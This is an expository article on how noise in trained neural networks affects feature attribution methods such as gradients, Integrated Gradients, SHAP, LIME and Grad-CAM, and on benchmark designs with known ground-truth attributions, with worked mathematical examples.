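# How noise in a trained neural network affects its explanations, and when attribution methods still find the right features

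## What a true explanation is, and what noise in a model means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with known answers on a set of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The trained network can predict very well without its users knowing why it gave a particular output, because nobody can work out the reason by reading millions of weights. Feature attribution is a widely used way to address this problem. An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table), meant to show how much each feature contributed to the network's output on one input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where the scores show how much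 each feature influenced the decision on one applicant.

Some people use attributions to check the network itself, while others use them to learn about the world through the network. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) gives a medical example of the second use: if a classifier can predict from tissue images how a disease will develop, its attributions might show which visual features go with a good or bad outcome.

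No trained network exactly matches the function it was meant to learn. Training stops after a finite time, the starting weights are random, some labels are wrong, and engineers compress the finished weights to save memory. Model noise here means any difference between the network and that function, and it can affect the attribution.

### What goes into an attribution

Woerl and colleagues write the weights as θ = T(θ₀, D), where θ₀ is the random starting weights, D is the training data and T is the training procedure. The weights determine the network f. An attribution method takes the network, one input x and the method's own settings, and returns the scores.

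- The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly, ∂f/∂xᵢ. A picture of its absolute values is a saliency map.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for missing features, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies by the difference between them: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
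- SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Features enter one at a time, and a feature's score is the change in the expected output when it enters, averaged over all possible orders of entry. With d features an exact calculation needs 2ᵈ evaluations, so most practical versions approximate.
- LIME makes many copies of the input with some features masked, runs the network on them and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original. The coefficients are the scores.
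- Occlusion replaces one feature or patch with a reference value and records how far the output falls.
- Grad-CAM applies to image networks with convolutional layers, which scan the image for patterns and produce a grid of activations for each pattern. It weights each grid in the last such layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds the grids up and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map.

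SHAP, LIME and occlusion are removal-based because they measure how the output changes when features are removed. SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad are additions to these methods. SmoothGrad averages attributions over noisy copies of the input, and NoiseGrad averages them over noisy copies of the weights.

A linear model makes the differences easy to see. Take f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, also use, and the input (2, 1, 0), where the output is 4. The input gradient is (1, 2, 3). It gives the third feature the top score although that feature, being zero, adds nothing to the output. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives (2, 2, 0), which adds up to 4. Occlusion with zeros gives the same, and so does LIME if it masks with zeros and fits without a penalty. For SHAP, in the version that fills in missing features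 independently of the others, the score on a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the distance from the feature's mean. With means of zero that is again (2, 2, 0). (Grad-CAM has no counterpart here, for want of a convolutional layer.)

If we move the baseline to (1, 1, 1), where the output is 6, Integrated Gradients changes to (1, 0, −3). The network and the input are the same, but we are now comparing the input with another case instead of with nothing.

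When features interact, attribution methods can disagree even with the same baseline. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature a credit of ½. Occlusion gives each feature a credit of 1, because removing either one reduces the output to zero. All three calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share their settings. Isolating the effect of a change in the network, such as added noise, therefore requires holding the method, baseline and every other setting fixed.

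### True to the model and true to the data

An attribution can be right about the network or about the world. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two notions of ground truth, the right answer an attribution is scored against. An attribution is true to the model if it matches the features that actually influence the network's prediction, even if the network relies on a spurious correlation. It is true to the data if it matches the features responsible for the outcome in the process that generated the data. Much of the literature calls being true to the model "faithfulness", which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines only as a relation between an explanation and the network.

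Chen and colleagues used the two phrases to describe a narrower choice about how a Shapley calculation should treat missing features. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the features already present, while the observational version fills them in with the values expected from the data given those features. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

Interventional and observational values disagree on real data. The researchers trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional values for body mass index were correctly zero, since the model never receives it. The observational values were nonzero, because body mass index correlates with the features the model does use. The observational values are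 wrong as a description of the model but defensible as a description of what correlates with mortality, and they could help an investigator who suspects that a model depends on a forbidden feature through its correlates.

The better version depended on the task. For a loan model, the researchers set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in order of their scores, and measured the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much further with the interventional order. For biology, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes were the right ones. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the true genes.

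Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, also helped the plain interventional values recover more true genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. Someone who wants explanations that are true to the data can therefore improve either the attribution method or the model, and in this experiment improving the model was much faster. The experiment dates from 2020 and used linear models, so the result may not carry over to deep networks. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) applies the same distinction between being true to the data and true to the model to a method that estimates attributions from data and predictions alone. Because the method has no access to the network, its attributions can at best be true to the data.

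*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) connects the distinction to two kinds of user. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against norms or facts she already has. A scientist wants to learn from the model once it has passed such checks. Model noise means something different to each. If mislabelled training images have made a network depend on a stamp in the corner, the auditor needs an attribution that highlights the stamp, but that attribution would mislead the scientist. A claim that noise damages explanations is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of truth the noise damages.

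### Two sources of error

For the scientist, the total error has two parts. Let f be the trained network and g the function it was meant to learn. Let R stand for the right attribution of a function at a given input, under one agreed definition of contribution, and A for what the method returns. Then

A(f) − R(g) = [A(f) − R(f)] + [R(f) − R(g)].

The bracket A(f) − R(f) is the method error, the difference between the scores and what this network actually uses. R(f) − R(g) is the network error, the difference between what the network uses and what the process uses. Freiesleben and colleagues give the closest formal version. They take g to be the optimal predictor, the function with the smallest possible expected error (for squared error, the average outcome given the features), and call the difference between its property and the trained network's property "model error". Their "estimation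 error" covers only the inaccuracy from computing the property on limited data. Method error here is broader because it also includes error from a method that is unsuited to the question, which more data would not fix.

Either part can be zero while the other is large. For a perfect network with a failing method, take an example from Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Suppose the real process has exactly this shape, so that the network error is nil. At x = 2 the input gradient is zero, although x is the only feature there is and has raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the correct score of 1. (The gradient is perfectly accurate about small changes, of course. The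 error arises when someone takes it for a contribution.)

For the reverse case, suppose that feature x₁ alone determines an outcome, y = x₁, and that x₂ equals x₁ in all the training data. A linear network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the data perfectly whenever its weights sum to 1. Because the two features have the same values, gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, adds the same amount to both weights at each step, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. Weights that start at (0.6, −0.2) end at (0.9, 0.1), and weights that start at (−0.2, 0.6) end at (0.1, 0.9). With a baseline of zeros, these final weights are also the attributions at the input (1, 1), and each pair accurately describes its own network. The correct attribution for the process that produced the outcome is (1, 0). The second network makes no errors on its training data, but its attributions give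 nine tenths of the credit to x₂, the wrong feature.

Finite observations alone cannot show which of several low-error models reflects the truth, and more data of the same sort would not help. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) makes this point by comparing the SHAP values of several such models with the known Shapley values of the true function.

Averaging over an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately for the same task, removes only part of the error. The two runs above average to (0.5, 0.5), which no longer depends on the random starting point but is still not (1, 0). *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) studies curves that show a feature's average effect over a whole dataset, and formally splits their squared error into model bias, model variance, estimation bias and estimation variance. Model variance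 is the scatter between trained models, which averaging can reduce. Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over all of them. The paper's proofs do not cover attributions of single inputs, but the same logic applies.

The two parts of the error can also cancel. In the gene experiment, observational values credited genes that the Lasso had dropped. This was an error in explaining the Lasso, but it partly corrected for the Lasso's omissions.

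With real networks, it is often impossible to tell whether a bad explanation comes from the network or the attribution method. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) applied Grad-CAM to two versions of the same chest X-ray network, which were equally good at detecting collapsed lung tissue (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The maps hit the region marked by human-drawn masks in 11% of cases for one version and 58% for the other. Such a score measures the network and the method together. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that when the ground truth comes from the dataset, nothing guarantees that the network has learned it, so a bad score could be due to either the network or the method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that an odd-looking explanation may be a failure of the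 method or may correctly show a fault in the network, and that visual inspection cannot determine which.

### Kinds of model noise

The formula θ = T(θ₀, D) gives a convenient order for the faults, according to where they enter.

- Short training cuts T off before the weights have settled.
- The random seed, the number that starts the random generator, determines θ₀ and usually also the order in which batches of examples pass through T.
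- Wrong labels and irrelevant inputs are faults in D. The network may fit the labels' errors, or give weight to features that have nothing to do with the outcome.
- Random changes to the weights alter θ after training, through faulty hardware or because an experimenter adds them on purpose.
- Compression also alters θ. Engineers store each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or set the least important weights to zero (pruning).
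- Re-initialised layers have lost their trained weights altogether, because an experimenter has replaced them with fresh random numbers. This is a test of whether an attribution depends on what the network has learned.

When a network is changed after training, a researcher can measure how much its attributions differ from those of the original network, even without knowing the correct attribution. A difference doesn't necessarily mean the attribution has become less accurate, because the changed network computes a different function and its correct attribution may have changed too.

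Woerl and colleagues call an influence extrinsic if it affects the attribution but is not part of the phenomenon under study. The architecture, starting weights and training scheme are extrinsic, while the true distribution behind the data is intrinsic. They measure one extrinsic influence, training randomness, with a signal-to-noise ratio. This is the size of the average attribution over many trained networks, divided by the spread of the attributions across those networks.

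Robustness to model noise differs from robustness in the more usual sense, which concerns changes to the input of a fixed network. Nielsen and colleagues ask that a small change in the input that doesn't change the decision should also barely change the attribution. With model noise, the network changes while the input stays the same. Neither kind of robustness guarantees the other. In the example with the copied feature, each network's gradient is the same at every input, so it is perfectly robust to changes in the input, but a different random start can change it from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

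### Measures of agreement

To compare an attribution with the right one, or with the attribution of another network, researchers mostly use four measures.

Rank correlation compares the order of two sets of scores, regardless of their size. Spearman's version is 1 when the orders are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If two rankings of five features differ only by a swap of the top two, it is 0.9.

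Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features in one list that are also among the k highest-ranked in the other. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses a form of this measure for text. If k words truly matter, precision is the fraction of those words that rank in the top k.

Intersection over union compares two regions, typically the highlighted part of an image and the part that should be highlighted. It divides the area they share by the total area they cover together. If two ten-pixel regions share five pixels, half of each region overlaps the other, but their intersection over union is 5/15, or one third. If the scores are continuous, someone has to choose the threshold at which a pixel counts as highlighted.

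Structural similarity comes from image processing and compares two maps window by window, in average brightness, contrast and pattern. The value for a window is (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + k) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + k)], where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances, σ₁₂ the covariance, and c and k two small constants. The average over all windows is 1 for identical maps.

Measures based on the order of feature importance do not capture many differences between explanations. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) tests several of these measures on a linear model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 and finds that they give the same score to large regions of quite different explanations. For example, attributions of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) both have the right order. Agreement between explanations can also be low when the network has not changed. In a 2022 experiment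 that Sarpong and Commey recount, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

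## How researchers build cases where the right attribution is known

To measure the method error A(f) − R(f), we need the network's right attribution, R(f), which nobody has for an ordinary trained network. *Zorro* (2021), which proposes an explanation method for graph data, compares collecting it to asking the trained model what it was thinking. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* adds that asking for it is nearly contradictory, because if we could extract the right scores from a network, we would not need an attribution method.

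Many evaluations therefore use a substitute, such as removing the features with the highest scores and recording how much the output changes. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how this goes wrong for a network whose output is on if either of two inputs is on. When both are on, removing one doesn't change the output, so whichever is removed first looks useless. Retraining the network without the top features has a similar flaw. If the original network used only x₁ and the retrained one does just as well with x₂, researchers would wrongly conclude that x₁ didn't matter.

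Researchers can instead build a case where the right attribution is known in advance. They have done this by controlling the data, the connections inside the network or, most strictly, every weight.

### Altered data

Zhou and colleagues imagine a network that detects cancer in X-rays, some of which come from a specialised cancer centre that stamps its images with the time. The stamp predicts cancer, so the network may use it. But the network may rely on the medical signs instead, in which case an attribution that ignores the stamp is correct. To know the right attribution, researchers therefore have to add a stamp and also make the medical signs less useful.

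1. They reassign the labels. Each image keeps its label with probability r and gets the opposite label otherwise. A network that uses only the original content can then expect to be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time. At r = 0.5 this is a coin toss.
2. They alter the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive image and none to the negative ones.
3. They train a network and test it on new images. If its accuracy is clearly above max(r, 1 − r), it must be using the alteration. Luck is not a serious worry: with 200 test images and r = 0.5, the chance of reaching 95% without the alteration is below 10⁻⁴³.
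4. They mark the region that the alteration can occupy in either class. Both classes count because absence is evidence too. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network may call an image negative because the top is empty, and the empty top then deserves credit.
5. They add up the absolute attribution scores inside the region and divide by the total for the image. At r = 0.5 the result should be close to 100%.

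In their 2021 experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, from scratch to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. The alterations were a blurred periphery, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels and a watermark. Of 100 networks trained at r = 0.5, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. The researchers tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on those 70.

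No method came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have put 40% there. The methods also tended to find a watermark more easily than the absence of one. The researchers suspect that the network detects the watermark and outputs "negative" by default, so a map for a negative prediction has no specific feature to highlight.

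The researchers also tracked the attributions during training. As accuracy rises, the network must rely more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should grow. It grew consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or erratic, so the maps would have been little help in judging whether a half-trained network had found the right feature. SHAP was also worse at finding small watermarks than large ones, although people most need help finding faint artefacts.

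When r is above 0.5, the birds themselves become informative again, so the altered features' correct share of the attribution is no longer 100%. The researchers use the Shapley value to set a lower limit on that share. Let a(·) be the accuracy achievable with a set of features, M the altered features and O the original ones. The credit due to M is ½[a(M) − a(∅) + a(M and O) − a(O)]. For a perfect classifier, a(M) and a(M and O) are 1, a(∅) is 0.5 and a(O) is at most r, so M's credit is at least ½(1.5 − r). Dividing by the total credit of 0.5 gives a minimum share of 1.5 − r, or 70% when r = 0.8. Across 120 networks, the share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, which is reasonable, but for other alterations even SHAP showed no such pattern.

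The procedure also works on text. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. They then examined attention, the weights a network gives words before combining them, which some people read as an attribution. The network was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. Yet articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. In a variant, only the articles in the first half of a review were informative, and they received an average of 15.9% of the attention over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Every run still exceeded 97% accuracy. Rationale models, which select some words and classify from those alone, did much better on the first dataset, but on the variant they sometimes selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones.

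A low share on such a test doesn't quite prove that the method failed. The guarantee is about accuracy, but most attribution methods explain the output score, which irrelevant features can shift without ever changing the network's answer. Suppose that the score is 5m + 0.2(z₁ + … + z₂₀), where m is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, each z is an irrelevant detail worth 1 or −1, and the network answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The details can shift the score by at most 4, so the network is always right. Yet its input gradient puts only 5/9 of the attribution on the watermark, which correctly describes the network. Training on coin-toss labels could well leave a network sensitive to such details, because it can memorise individual birds. Zhou and colleagues reply, in effect, that users need to know where the accuracy comes from, and that a share near 100% is a reasonable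 demand. But some of SHAP's missing 31% may be model noise that the method described correctly, and we can't determine how much from this design.

### Restricted architectures

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, remove this doubt for part of the image by preventing that part from affecting the output. They start from an older test, the Grid Pointing Game, which arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the positive attribution for one class falls on its own photograph. A low result is ambiguous because features of one photograph may really raise the network's score for another's class, for example when the grid contains two breeds of dog.

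In their version, DiFull (for "fully disconnected"), each of four photographs in a grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The head is the last part of the network and turns detected patterns into class scores. Each head is disconnected from the other three photographs, so any attribution of its output to them is wrong. A perfect method scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly over the grid scores 0.25. The researchers also put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

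On networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the input gradient and Integrated Gradients scored almost perfectly. This is expected, because a pixel that can't affect the output has a gradient of zero. Occlusion also did well, because hiding such pixels doesn't change the output. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, because it averages the gradients over the whole grid and so loses the information about which copy mattered. RISE, a removal-based method that hides random parts of the image, also did poorly, because it gives irrelevant pixels some of the credit for relevant ones that are visible at the same time.

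The gradient methods looked much worse on the ordinary grid. When applied to the input pixels, they put positive scores outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it. Cutting the connections removes the problem, so much of that scatter probably reflects the network's real sensitivity to the other photographs rather than an error in the method. Rao and colleagues are more cautious and say it is hard to tell without ground truth.

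The researchers call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient, because a method that highlighted the correct photograph uniformly would score 1 without identifying any features within it. DiFull is also artificial, so they tried a milder arrangement, DiPart, in which neighbouring photographs can still influence each other near their borders, and got similar results.

### Hand-set weights

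Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set a network's weights by hand instead of training it, so that they know the right score for every pixel. One of their networks decides which of four colours covers the most pixels in an image of coloured patches on a dark grey background. Each colour is given as whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue, and the grey is (20, 20, 20).

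The network recognises a colour with ordinary ReLU units. For whole numbers, ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the "greater than 127" unit from the "greater than 126" unit gives 1 only when x is exactly 127. To detect the orange (255, 127, 0), the network adds three such number detectors, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, which leaves 1 if all three numbers match and 0 otherwise. Convolutional layers then count the matches for each colour, and a final step converts the counts into probabilities that sum to 1. The right score is 1 for each pixel of the winning colour, which raises that colour's probability, −1 for each pixel of a rival colour, which lowers it, and 0 for the background, which has no effect.

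The researchers also built in a fault by adding channels that respond only to colours other than the four colours and the background. Random connections carry this response into the count, imitating the erratic behaviour of trained networks on inputs unlike their training data.

They score each method by precision (the share of its attribution that lies on the right pixels) and recall (how much of the right attribution it recovers). A method passes if its F₁ score, the harmonic mean of the two, is at least 0.5.

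| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Baseline equal to the true background (20, 20, 20) | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Black baseline (0, 0, 0) | Fail |
| LIME | Image divided by SAM, a large segmentation model | Pass, even at 0.6 |
| LIME | Image divided by Quickshift, an older algorithm | Pass at 0.5, fail at 0.6 |
| LIME | Image divided by the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fail |
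| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | Signs ignored | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels separately | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Positive pixels only, against a blurred answer | Pass |

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the average gradient along the path between them, so background pixels score zero when the baseline is the true background. With a black baseline, the difference is 20 in each colour, and the path from black to grey passes through colours that trigger the faulty channels, so the background receives random positive and negative scores. Black is a common default baseline, and it looks almost the same as the dark grey background to a person. In another hand-set network, which counts white pixels on black, the default baseline matches the true background, and Integrated Gradients was nearly perfect.

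Zhang and colleagues knew the correct attributions, so they could also test the metrics that researchers use when these are unknown. One such metric, Insertion, adds pixels to a blank image in order of their attribution scores and measures the output. The rank correlation between its ranking of attribution methods and the true ranking was 0.42 without the fault and 0.02 with it. For Deletion, which removes pixels, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. So unintended behaviour in a network can make both attributions and their evaluation less reliable.

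A method that fails in AttributionLab is unreliable for at least one network, but passing is only weak evidence that it works on others. The researchers acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones. They also did not include transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### When a trained network ignores the designed features

Zhang and colleagues set their network's weights by hand because a network trained on designed data may not use the designed features. To show this, they trained a network on two images, one with a rectangle in the center and one with a circle, each with a smaller object of the same shape near the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy and was still always right when shown only the edge objects. With only the central objects, it was right half the time, which is chance. An evaluator who expected credit on both objects would have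 marked a correct attribution as wrong. The experiment shows that this can happen, but with one training image per class it can't show how often.

In a more realistic case, a 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched their class perfectly. The trained network was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on the same data and found high accuracy on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. The background was enough to classify the images, but nothing showed that the network ignored the animal. The dataset's design was also flawed, because a background with a dog-shaped hole still contains the dog's outline.

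Graph neural networks, whose input is a set of nodes joined by links (such as a molecule's atoms and bonds), have the same problem. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, chose synthetic graph tasks because they could compute the ground truth. A typical benchmark plants a small pattern, such as a "house" of five nodes, in a random graph, lets the pattern determine the class and checks whether the explanation finds it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) warned against this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. One of their points, according to Chaszczewicz (2023) in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, is that a network can use bias terms, constants it adds regardless of the input, to give one class as its default answer and learn to recognise only the other class's pattern. The default class's pattern then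 plays no part in the prediction. A weak network may not have learned the pattern at all, and some architectures are poorly suited to it.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports a related fault, that patterns smaller than the full house can be enough for the right prediction. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that in some benchmarks even a random node or link can recover the supposed ground truth, so a good score means little. Even so, Tortorella (2025) still describes datasets with annotated ground-truth patterns as the usual starting point for evaluating graph explanations.

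Zhang and colleagues count Zhou's procedure among the designs with this weakness, which seems only partly right. Label reassignment forces an accurate network to use something in the altered region, but not necessarily everything in it. The watermark consisted of the letters "IMG" and four random digits, and a network could rely on only the letters. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the total attribution in the region, not how it is distributed there.

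### What the designs can measure about model noise

Altered data is the only one of these designs that creates the case through training, so it is the natural choice for studying random seeds, short training and wrong labels. A researcher can train many networks on the same altered images and measure how the region's share of the attribution varies. A drop in that share is ambiguous, though, because the noisier network may really respond more to irrelevant details, as in the 20-detail example above. Measuring accuracy as well helps only partly, because the irrelevant details in that example never caused a wrong answer.

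DiFull avoids this ambiguity for the disconnected photographs. Its guarantee comes from the missing connections, so it holds for any weights, whether trained, damaged, compressed or random. If someone adds noise to the weights and attribution appears on a disconnected photograph, the attribution method is at fault. The design can't show whether noise has changed which parts of the connected photograph matter, though users often want to know this.

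A network with hand-set weights computes exactly the function its designers intended on the intended inputs, so its network error there is zero. Researchers can therefore add a known fault and study its effect in isolation. The faulty colour channels are already a small experiment of this kind, since they do nothing on the intended images but corrupt an attribution whose baseline includes colours outside the intended set. Changes to the weights used for counting are harder to interpret, because researchers then have to work out the right answer again.

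## How a small error in the network becomes a large error in the attribution

An error too small to notice in a function's outputs can dominate its attribution. A two-feature formula with a known error is enough to show this, without a neural network.

A small error in a linear model doesn't so easily become a large error in the attribution. Suppose the true function is v₁x₁ + … + v_d x_d and the learned one is w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The gradient of a linear function is its list of weights at every input, so the error in the gradient equals the error in the weights, w − v. If training leaves a weight at 1.01 instead of 1, the gradient for that feature is off by 0.01.

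The output errors of a linear model also limit its gradient error. If the features can take any combination of values between −1 and 1, the largest output error is |w₁ − v₁| + … + |w_d − v_d|. So if the model's output is never wrong by more than 0.01 on these inputs, no weight is wrong by more than 0.01. This argument doesn't apply to the earlier example with the copied feature, where the outputs could be perfect while the weights were wrong because x₂ always equalled x₁.

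### A worked example

Let the true function be g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, and let the network have learned

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(100(x₁ − x₂)).

A sine lies between −1 and 1, so no output is wrong by more than 0.01. We explain the output at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. For the true function, every method discussed here attributes 1 to each input.

**Gradient.** The derivative of sin(100u) is 100 cos(100u), and the 100 cancels the 0.01. So

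∂f/∂x₁ = 1 + cos(100(x₁ − x₂)) and ∂f/∂x₂ = 1 − cos(100(x₁ − x₂)).

At (1, 1) the difference x₁ − x₂ is zero, and cos 0 = 1. The gradient is (2, 0).

**Integrated Gradients** averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1). Since x₁ − x₂ is zero everywhere on this path, the gradient is always (2, 0), and so is its average. Multiplying elementwise by the difference between input and baseline, (1, 1), gives an attribution of (2, 0).

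**Shapley values.** These need only four outputs. With the angle in radians, sin 100 ≈ −0.506, so

- f(0, 0) = 0
- f(1, 0) = 1 + 0.01 sin 100 ≈ 0.995
- f(0, 1) = 1 − 0.01 sin 100 ≈ 1.005
- f(1, 1) = 2

Adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 0.995, and adding it second raises the output from 1.005 to 2, so x₁ contributes 0.995 in either order. Likewise, x₂ contributes 1.005 in either order. The Shapley values are therefore (0.995, 1.005), and occlusion gives the same scores.

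The gradient and Integrated Gradients therefore assign all the credit to one of two equally important features, while the Shapley values are off by 0.005. However, Integrated Gradients does unusually badly at the point (1, 1), as two other inputs show.

| Input | Right contributions | Gradient (right answer (1, 1)) | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.995, 1.005) |
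| (1, 0.95) | (1, 0.95) | (1.28, 0.72) | (0.81, 1.13) | (0.996, 0.944) |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (1.96, 0.04) | (0.995, 0.503) | (0.995, 0.503) |

At (1, 0.5) the path crosses several waves of the sine, so the errors in the gradient nearly cancel when averaged. On the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂, the path runs along a wave, so the errors don't cancel. If the two features were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 2% of inputs would lie within 0.01 of the diagonal. If they were strongly correlated, many more would. If x₂ always equaled x₁, every real input would lie on the diagonal, where the sine term is zero. The network would then make no errors on real data, but Integrated Gradients would still give x₁ all the credit.

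As in the earlier ReLU example, whether the attribution (2, 0) is wrong about the network depends on what we mean by contribution. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.001 raises the output by almost exactly 0.002, but raising it from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by only 0.095. If contribution means sensitivity to tiny changes, the attribution matches the model, and all of the error is network error in the earlier formula. If contribution means the effect of removing a feature, the network error is only 0.005. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a tension between fidelity to the function at the point itself and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood.

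### Output error and gradient error

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear, meaning that the attribution of a sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that an ensemble's attribution is therefore the weighted average of its members' attributions. Linearity also means that the attribution error is the attribution of the error term. In the example, the Integrated Gradients attribution of the sine term at the point (1, 1) is (1, −1).

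Those two scores have to cancel because the scores must add up to the change in output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, calls this rule completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of the scores their meaning. But completeness is a single equation, and there are as many scores as features, so an accurate network guarantees an accurate total but not an accurate division among the features. If we replace the 100 in the sine by 1,000, the output error is still at most 0.01, yet Integrated Gradients at (1, 1) gives (11, −9), which also sums to 2. The Shapley values are then (1.008, 0.992).

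*ARC* (2022), a paper on imitation learning, proves that the gradient error can be arbitrarily large even when the approximation error is small. For any differentiable function, any small ε and any large D, there is an approximation that is within ε of the function everywhere but whose gradient is off by at least D somewhere.

The theorem shows that such approximations exist but doesn't show that training finds them. An error that stays small but has a large gradient must bend sharply, because it has to turn back before it grows too large. Suppose the error is at most ε everywhere and its second derivative, which measures bending, is at most K. Comparing the error at two points, a distance h on either side of an input, shows that its slope at the input is at most ε/h + Kh/2. Choosing h to minimize this bound gives √(2εK). With ε = 0.01 and K = 1, the gradient with respect to each feature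 is off by at most about 0.14. In the worked example, K is 100, so the bound is 1.41, and the actual gradient error is 1.

*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect small, fast ripples of this kind in some trained networks. It concerns benign overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its training labels and still predicts new cases well. For regression with a fixed number of features, the paper proves for a range of models that this is possible only if the model's derivatives are large enough. It also proves that infinitely wide ReLU networks do not overfit benignly, but can if small high-frequency fluctuations are added to the activation function. So some models need ripples to fit noise and still predict well, but the theory doesn't show that standard ReLU networks acquire them. The sine is best read as showing that accuracy doesn't rule out large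 errors in the attribution. Researchers study how large these errors are in practice by training the same network many times.

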